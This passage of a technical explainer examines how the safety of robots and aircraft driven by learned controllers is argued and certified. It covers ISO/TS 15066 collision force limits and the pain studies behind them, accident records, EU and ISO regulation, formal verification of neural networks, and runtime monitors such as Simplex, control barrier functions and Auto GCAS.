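The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue. The robot arrives at speed v and the tissue compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its peak. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed, and comparing the kinetic energy before and after shows how much energy has gone into the tissue:

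energy in the tissue = ½ × reduced mass × v²

reduced mass = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)

A spring of stiffness k under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the permitted speed:

permitted speed = permitted force / √(reduced mass × body stiffness)

The standard estimates a robot's effective mass as the mass of whatever it is carrying plus half the mass of its moving parts. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the mass of the moving parts of the UR10e, a common factory arm, as about 30 kg, so its effective mass is about 15 kg when it carries nothing.

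For the back of the hand, the specification allows 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 newtons after that, and it gives a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give the hand's effective mass as 0.6 kg. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The specification doubles the force limit for brief impacts. A trapped body part cannot recoil, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite and the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 15 kg.

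| Contact with the empty UR10e | Force limit | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against a table | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Chest, trapped against a wall | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.23 m/s |

A free hand is light, so the robot knocks it aside, but if the robot could trap the hand, the permitted speed is ten times lower. With its maximum load of 12.5 kg, the robot would have to slow to just under 0.10 metres per second near a hand it might trap. In the model, force is proportional to speed, so at 2 metres per second the empty arm would hit a free chest with about 1,040 newtons. Strong, fast robots therefore gain little from this approach unless they slow down a great deal around people.

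*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a reduced-speed mode from the final draft of Part 2, in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. That limit is nearly twice the speed the formula permits for a trapped hand.

### How well the model predicts real collisions

Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial robots against a force-measuring device that could not recoil. They used a formula to calculate the speed at which each robot should produce the permitted 280 newtons on a trapped hand. At its calculated speed, the Techman TM5 produced 427 newtons when it struck near the centre of its working area and 292 newtons further out. For contact with the back, the formula overestimated the force by more than 100 newtons. They concluded that engineers should not rely on the formula for trapped hands.

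The errors can also make the prescribed speed lower than safety requires. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions and found that in some cases a robot could move at up to four times that speed and still stay within the force limits. A soft covering reduced the force of brief impacts by about 40 percent. Both teams recommend measuring forces on the actual installation, because the forces depend on the robot's posture, its settings and how quickly it reacts to a collision.

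Kirschner and colleagues estimated that testing three contact points for two body parts takes a little over five hours, and the integrator must repeat the tests whenever the installation changes. This is tolerable for an arm that repeats one path all year. But a learned controller may move the arm towards a person from any direction and in any posture, and the robot's effective mass varies with both. Zanella and colleagues show that the standard's simple mass estimate is conservative in some postures and unsafe in others. A company using a learned controller would have to test the worst postures the arm can reach, or cap the speed low enough to be safe in all of them.

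### The pain studies behind the limits

The contact limits are based on the onset of pain, which comes well before serious injury. The pressure limits draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small metal probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body until each reported pain. The evidence for the force limits is weaker. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary, because those limits come from unverified data in a literature survey.

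*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports a series of studies meant to replace them. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so they would not tense up before each contact. To test clamping, a tester turned a hand crank to press a rod against the body until the volunteer pushed a switch. To test impacts, a weighted pendulum struck the volunteer a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop".

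The new results roughly support the specification's old impact limit for the hand, giving 250 newtons compared with 280, but not its limit for the chest, which is also 280. Half of the 39 volunteers struck on the breastbone reported pain at 68 newtons or less, and the least sensitive reported it at 240, so the chest limit is above the pain threshold of everyone in the test.

Even at the new limits, most people would feel some pain. Behrens and Pliske followed the specification's convention and set each limit at the third quartile, the value below which three-quarters of the volunteers' pain thresholds fall.

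Behrens and Pliske also tried to reproduce the Mainz pressure results with the same device and got much lower values at most places. For the abdomen, they recommend 40 newtons per square centimetre instead of 140. For Class I robots, Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 newtons on the smallest permitted test area gives 100 newtons per square centimetre. That is below every Mainz limit but above the limits Behrens and Pliske recommend for 20 of the 29 body locations.

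Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of the standard still uses the 2016 contact limits. Engineers cannot simply substitute the new force limits, because Fraunhofer IFF, the institute behind the new studies, warns that using them with the old stiffness values would give incorrect results.

Pain begins at a lower force than injury, which leaves some margin. In a Korean experiment, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, volunteers began to feel pain below the specification's limits, but the most they could bear was above them, and very few had even minor bruising afterwards. The limits probably prevent serious injury to a healthy adult struck by a blunt surface on the arm or trunk, even though they permit more pain than intended.

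Several kinds of contact fall outside that evidence:

- **Sharp or narrow objects.** Pressure is force divided by area. At the Mainz limit for the breastbone, 120 newtons per square centimetre, a tool tip touching a tenth of a square centimetre reaches the limit at only 12 newtons.
- **The head and neck.** Physicians advising Behrens and Pliske ruled out any tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could make a volunteer lose consciousness. The eyes are not among the 29 locations. Fraunhofer IFF noted in a presentation that the specification did not allow impacts to the head and neck at all.
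- **Children.** All of the Mainz volunteers were adults. A small child's head may also be at the height of an adult's chest or hand, so a movement that is acceptable beside a worker could be a forbidden blow to the head beside a child.

The ban on head contact weakens the claim that the controller need not be trusted. An integrator can keep a robot arm below the height of a standing worker's head, but the worker may bend down. Among the public, a head may be anywhere, so the robot has to detect it and steer around it.

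### What accident records show

Layne (2023) counted 41 deaths, between one and two a year, in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Stationary robots were involved in 83 percent of them, and in 78 percent a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* cites an earlier count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Both counts came from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The totals depend on how researchers search the records, and NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that a standard classification of robot injuries would make cases easier to identify.

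Newer data cover injuries as well. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. It recommends detection systems that can recognise individual limbs, and post-contact measures that focus on preventing finger amputations. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

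Clamping was a known danger long before anyone wrote contact limits. CDC (1985) described a robot pinning a worker against a fixed pole. Neither the victim nor the other workers seem to have recognised the gap between the robot and the pole as a hazard.

These records broadly support limiting force, since most of the harm came from strong machines crushing or striking people. They cannot show how well the limits work, because most of the robots were probably conventional heavy machines and the counts do not include how many hours people spent near each type. Severe injury reports also leave out the bruises that a force-limited robot would likely cause.

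### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Humanoids are a hard case for the industry's argument because they are heavy and need strong, fast joints to keep their balance. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in US federal court, alleging that it had fired him in September for raising safety concerns. According to the complaint, he had warned executives that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and one robot had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

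Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called the allegations false and promised to discredit them in court. The claim about force is physically plausible for a machine of that kind, but it comes from one party in an employment dispute. Published impact measurements would be better evidence than either side's statements.

### Robots among the public

ISO 10218 does not cover most of the situations in which a bystander might meet a robot. It excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can access, along with military, law enforcement, medical and airborne uses. Part 2 also does not address hazards that arise when the public or "non-working adults" have access, or hazards from the movement of a robot mounted on a mobile platform. A manufacturer could therefore apply the standard to a factory humanoid's arms but not to its walking. A company that advertises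 compliance with ISO 10218 for a robot in a shopping centre is relying on limits written for trained adults.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. It treats a wrong autonomous decision as a hazard in its own right, which is less necessary in ISO 10218 when a robot repeats a fixed program. But it excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices, military robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour. A humanoid performing for a crowd does not clearly belong to any of the three types. Stopping a humanoid may not make it safe, because it can fall on someone when its motors lose power.

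The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will address learned behaviour directly when it replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

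The Regulation is stricter when machine learning performs a safety function. If that function has fully or partly self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer needs an independent body to assess it. Lawyers and engineers can still argue over whether a network counts as self-evolving if its training ended before the sale.

This gives manufacturers a reason to adopt the industry's preferred design. If a network only plans movements and conventional electronics cap the force, the network performs no safety function and does not trigger the independent assessment. A network that detects people so that the robot can keep its distance probably does trigger it. Manufacturers will also need updated standards to show compliance, because the European annex to the 2025 edition of Part 2 matches its clauses to the outgoing Directive.

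ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, makes a similar distinction in more detail. It classifies each use of AI by its connection to safety, from a network that makes decisions inside a safety function to one kept so separate that it cannot affect safety. Networks that affect safety indirectly fall in between. A learned arm controller under a force cap could be one of these, because a poor controller would hit people more often and so rely on the cap more often.

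The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. These classes are unrelated to the robot classes in ISO 10218. The report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. A follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples.

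## The case for proving a learned controller correct

A force cap makes a controller's mistakes harmless, but it cannot keep a drone clear of aircraft or a strong robot's arm away from people's heads. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, want to rule out the mistakes themselves by proving mathematically that a network produces no forbidden output for any input in a stated region.

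Proving a learned controller correct is attractive because a proof covers inputs that no test will reach. If a controller takes five numbers as input and engineers try 1,000 values of each, they have 10¹⁵ combinations to test, which would take a computer about 32 years at a million per second. Even then, they would not know for certain how the controller behaves at the values in between, which a proof does cover. A proof also avoids aviation's problem of estimating failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. The hardware can still break, but the design error that the proof rules out cannot occur within the region it covers, so nobody has to estimate how often it does.

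### Stating the problem exactly

Call the network f, the set of inputs under consideration X and the set of forbidden outputs B. A verifier is a program that tries to show that

no x in X gives an output f(x) in B

X is usually a range for each input, such as a distance to the person of 0.5 to 2 metres and an approach speed of up to 4 metres per second. B might then be any commanded speed above 0.25 metres per second. The verifier may find a proof, or it may find a counterexample, meaning an input in X that gives a forbidden output. Often it runs out of time, and the engineers still don't know whether a counterexample exists.

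Most networks in this research use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. With every unit fixed in one of these two states, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, which is too many to check one by one.

### Two neurons by hand

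Take a network with one input x, the sideways error of a small vehicle, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs process it, and the network adds their outputs to set a motor speed y:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The wiring is the same as in the small example that *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses to explain its verifier. The specification here is that y never exceeds 1.5.

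Bound propagation calculates the range of possible outputs one layer at a time. With x between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose because the calculation allows for both units outputting 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and computes the bounds again for each:

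- If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is zero or less, the first unit gives 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds. With a limit of 0.8, neither case would have passed, and a search would have found a counterexample at x = 1.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels and y is at most 1. This works because both bounds are written in terms of the same x. In a deep network the bounds loosen somewhat at every layer, so the verifier usually has to split somewhere.

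### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft when and how sharply to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount of memory for certified aircraft computers. They then explored replacing the table with a set of 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

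The system chooses one of 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The chosen network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which can give a wrong answer anywhere between the tested points. Their verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. During its search, it temporarily allows a ReLU to have an output that doesn't match its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits on a unit, treating the unit's active and inactive states as separate cases,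 only after five repairs have failed to resolve the mismatch. Splitting on about 10 percent of the units often fixed the state of all the others, so the search covered far fewer than 10⁹⁰ cases.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. In the 171 resulting queries, Reluplex proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. The queries it settled took about ten days of computing. It proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

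Nearly all the refutations concerned one property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst of the five scores when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification. A verifier can only detect that a network and a specification disagree, and somebody then has to decide which one to change.

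Verifying the same networks is now routine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 queries in the competition's version of the problem, proving 139 and refuting 47. Each query had a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set took at most six hours. MathWorks has included a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, with its software since release R2026a.

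### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP runs verifiers from different research groups on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It computes straight-line bounds like those in the example on graphics processors, adjusts the lines to tighten them, and splits where they are still too loose. These are some of its 2025 results:

| Network's task | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled | Time limit |
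|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 s |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 100 s |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 100 s |
| Photographs, transformer network | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 100 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 | 480 s |

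The organisers of the photograph sets removed many easy queries beforehand, so these rates understate the tool's success on typical queries. A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries let only one pixel vary. The transformer in the table was much harder, although it has about 2,000 times fewer parameters.

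The main weakness of the image results is that each proof covers very little. A typical query checks whether any tiny change in the brightness of one photograph's pixels could change the network's answer. For the transformers, the permitted change was one step on a scale of 255. Those two networks classified only about 60 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and proving that small changes don't affect a correct answer does not improve that figure. Another set of queries, meant for indoor robots, covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

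For ACAS Xu, the input set X can cover a large block of airspace, because each input is a physical quantity with an obvious range. Nobody knows how to define the set of all images with a child in them. The formal-methods argument is therefore much stronger for a controller that receives positions and speeds than for the camera network that supplies them. If the camera network misses a person, a proof about the controller still holds, but it applies to a scene without that person.

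*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest of 13 tools and 3,618 queries. The runner-up was vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Writing a competitive verifier used to take specialists years, so a lack of tools is becoming a weaker reason not to attempt a proof.

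### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. In one set of 50 queries in the 2025 contest, every query had a hidden counterexample, so any "proof" was probably a mistake. NeuralSAT returned 12 proofs on that set and CORA returned 18. On the photographs with 100 classes, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 queries, and counterexamples contradicted 19 of them once the judges allowed for rounding. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

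Rounding can also undermine a proof. Most proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but a computer rounds after nearly every step, and two computers may round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs for which a network violated the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the contest twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. Wrong answers in the main track rose from 62 to 495. Most came from SobolBox, whose sampling method does not guarantee sound proofs, but the count for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers under either rule.

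The organisers tightened the rules for 2026. A counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and one whose output misses the forbidden set by less than 0.0001 no longer overturns another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results in borderline cases can still depend on the details of how a computer runs the network.

Rounding is more than a scoring problem, since it caused the Patriot's clock error. Engineers can deal with much of it by proving a margin. Suppose a proof shows that the dangerous option's score is always worse than the best option's by at least 0.01, and rounding on the aircraft's computer can shift the scores by at most 0.0001. The proof then carries over to the deployed code, provided that someone has established the 0.0001 limit for that computer. The verifier's own rounding needs similar care. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps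 and repaired it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues admit that this does not guarantee a sound result. Kaulen and colleagues want future contests to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

### How hard the worst case is

Katz and colleagues showed that, in verifying a ReLU network, deciding whether any input violates the required property is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a violating input by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true.

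VNN-COMP includes 100 queries that encode 3-SAT formulas as neural network verification problems. Each variable in a formula becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes whether the clauses hold, and the other half rejects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1, using an expression such as x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula. Individual cases of an NP-complete problem need not be hard, however, and in 2025 three tools settled all 100 queries, with formulas of up to 100 variables.

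NP-completeness also does not mean that the worst case needs exponential time. Theorists argued that it does from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Encoding 3-SAT as a network takes few enough neurons that the hypothesis implied exponential time for verifying networks too. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so that argument no longer holds. ReLU verification is still NP-complete. It would have a polynomial-time algorithm if P equals NP, which is still an open question.

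None of the verifiers in the 2026 contest gained from this, because the teams had submitted them by mid-July. Later ones may not gain much either. To use a faster 3-SAT algorithm, a verifier would have to write out the network's arithmetic bit by bit, which could take a million variables for an ACAS Xu network. An algorithm that needs 2 to the power N/log₂N steps for N variables is faster than exponential, but at a million variables it needs about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2³⁰⁰ needed to try every on/off combination of the network's 300 ReLUs.

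### The controller and the physics together

To prove that two aircraft will not collide, the verifier has to analyze the closed loop, in which the controller acts, the aircraft move, and the controller responds to the new situation. A proof that ACAS Xu gives the right advice covers only the controller's part of that loop.

Reachability analysis takes a set of possible starting states and bounds every command the network could give for them. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could be in one control period later. Repeating this produces a chain of reachable sets. If none of them overlaps the forbidden region, the machine is safe for the control periods they cover, from every starting state in the original set.

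Each computed set has to be slightly larger than the true set to be certain of containing it, and the excess carries over into the next step. Suppose a robot's position error is between −1 and 1, and the controller corrects half of the error each step. The true range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. A crude verifier uses only the fact that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5, not that it always opposes the error, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk about a thousandfold.

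Better tools carry formulas that link each state to the starting state, and divide the starting set into smaller pieces. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems. All four proved that a car with a learned cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes, each taking about three seconds or less. CORA needed 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor climbs to about one metre and settles there within five seconds. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction.

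No tool has yet solved a spacecraft docking problem that lasts 40 seconds. The simulated flights look stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA "explodes over time". These controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, so tools that analyze a controller in closed loop are well behind tools that examine a network on its own.

The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to prove correct. In one problem, a robot has to drive around a fixed obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The verifier CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of nearby states. A manufacturer that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training. But if the obstacle were a moving child, the verifier would have to include every path the child might take, and those paths would soon fill the space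 around the robot.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this method to AI systems in general. Each system would come with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that it does so with at least a stated probability. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is a co-author.

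ARIA, a British government research agency, launched a related programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with a budget of £59 million. Under Dalrymple's original plan, AI systems would help experts write the world models and find the proofs. A "gatekeeper" would then let an AI system act in a particular setting, such as a power grid, only after checking the system against those models and proofs. The hope is that better AI will make the most laborious part of formal methods much easier. Vibecheck is modest evidence of this for verifiers, but it doesn't show whether anyone can write a good world model.

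Critics reply that a proof is only as good as that model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs concern symbols and that the physical world is mostly too complicated to capture in them. One ARCH-COMP problem illustrates this. A collision-avoidance system advises a pilot each second whether to climb or descend, and for most of its advice the pilot can choose among several accelerations. The aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another one below it. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but with the same networks, both found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer.

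The same thing happens in a pendulum problem that involves no human. Three tools modelled a controller that updates its command 20 times a second, and all three proved that it meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that responds continuously, and it found a violation.

Supporters can fairly reply that every method depends on assumptions, and that formal methods at least force engineers to write them down. An investigator who reads "the pilot picks the middle acceleration" can challenge it at once, but a similar gap in a test programme may go unnoticed for years. While the machine is in use, engineers can also measure whether an assumption holds. This argument works well for aircraft and spacecraft, whose motion follows well-known equations. It is weaker for a machine in a crowd, because no equation predicts what the people will do, and "do not hurt a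 bystander" is hard to write as a specification. A manufacturer can also avoid much of the difficulty by verifying only a small monitor that can overrule the large network.

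## The case for restricting a learned controller with a monitor

Larger networks are usually harder to verify, and retraining one means verifying it again. Supporters of runtime monitoring would therefore certify only the monitor. If the monitor reliably keeps the machine inside a safe region, no error by the learned controller can hurt anyone.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety argument gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they update the controller. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller makes decisions, so it works equally well for a neural network or a human pilot. A developer could retrain the network every week and keep the same certified monitor.

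The robot industry's force cap is attractive for a similar reason, but it slows every movement. A monitor intervenes only when a movement leads towards danger, so the machine can be fast and strong the rest of the time. Hobbs and colleagues still want developers to have some confidence in the main controller, and don't see the monitor as a substitute for that confidence.

### The Simplex architecture

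The standard design is called Simplex. It has four parts:

- **The main controller** does the job well, but nobody has verified it.
- **The backup controller** does something simple that engineers can verify, such as braking.
- **The monitor** checks whether the machine is about to leave the safe region.
- **The switching logic** decides which controller's command reaches the motors.

Many times a second, the main controller proposes a command. The monitor uses a model of the machine to calculate where that command would put the machine one step later, then checks whether the backup could still keep it safe from there. If so, the switch passes the command on, and otherwise it sends the backup's command.

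If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, it never leaves the safe region, however bad the main controller's commands are. At each step, either the command leads to another such state or the backup takes over in the current one, where it can still keep the machine safe.

The safe region excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but an accident can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, although this becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends in a state the machine can remain in, such as parked for a ground robot or circling for an aeroplane. These simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run.

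The backup may not need to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, let an unverified backup propose a complete escape plan, which the monitor checks before accepting. If a later plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions within the group, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

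A conservative backup controller also restricts the whole machine, because the main controller may enter only states from which the backup could return the machine to safety. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by giving a mobile robot several verified backups and computing the safe region for the current context as the robot drives. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and also with a main controller trained by imitation.

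### ASTM F3269

ASTM International, a standards body, applied this design to uncrewed aircraft in F3269, its first standard for run time assurance, first published in 2017. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Simplex design behind the standard as a near-term route to certification, and report that a second edition allowed for other kinds of safety filter.

F3269 allows for several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Engineers can verify each separately, but the switching logic then has to choose between them when two are triggered at once. One research system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might climb away from a hillside and cross into a no-fly zone. A single integrated backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the hillside and the no-fly zone, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that integration adds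 a lot of cost and time.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

A Simplex switch accepts or rejects the whole command. A safety filter adjusts the command by as little as possible. It needs a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Researchers call a suitable h a control barrier function. The filter enforces one condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

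The constant α sets how fast the machine may use up its safety margin, h. If h is 4 metres and α is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 4 metres per second. When h is 1 metre, it may fall by at most 1 metre per second, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the margin never becomes negative.

At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the command u that minimises (u − learned command)², subject to the condition on h and the machine's physical limits

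For many machines the condition is linear in u, so an onboard computer can solve this quickly.

Take a vehicle moving at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at distance d. The command u is its acceleration, and its strongest braking is b. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, so a natural choice for h is the gap that would remain if it braked fully now:

h = d − v²/2b

The distance falls at rate v, and the command changes the stopping distance at rate vu/b. So h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/b). Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives the highest acceleration the filter permits:

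u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose α is 1 per second, and the vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is then 1 metre. The learned controller has not detected the obstacle and commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The table shows the filter's response at different distances, all at this speed.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent |
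|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 3 m | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

Full braking leaves h unchanged, so the filter always has at least one permitted command. A Simplex switch checking ten times a second would still let the vehicle accelerate at 2 metres, then brake fully at almost the last moment. Hobbs and colleagues consider filters smoother for this reason, but Jäger and colleagues list rapid back-and-forth commands as a drawback of filters too.

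The guarantee, like a proof, depends on the model. If a wet floor halves the braking, a vehicle that starts to brake in the bottom row hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the filter works as designed. Engineers can use the worst-case braking figure, but the vehicle then slows down earlier on dry floors too.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16s in 2014, has the best flight record for this approach. Its main controller is the pilot. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position. When that path is about to enter a buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

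In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was calling for a recovery for the third time when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can turn the system off, so it would have prevented few collisions if it annoyed them. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

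To define interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the pilots' ratings, engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or choose a smaller buffer for low flying, and the system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling.

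Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's undated *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The current total may well be higher than either. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

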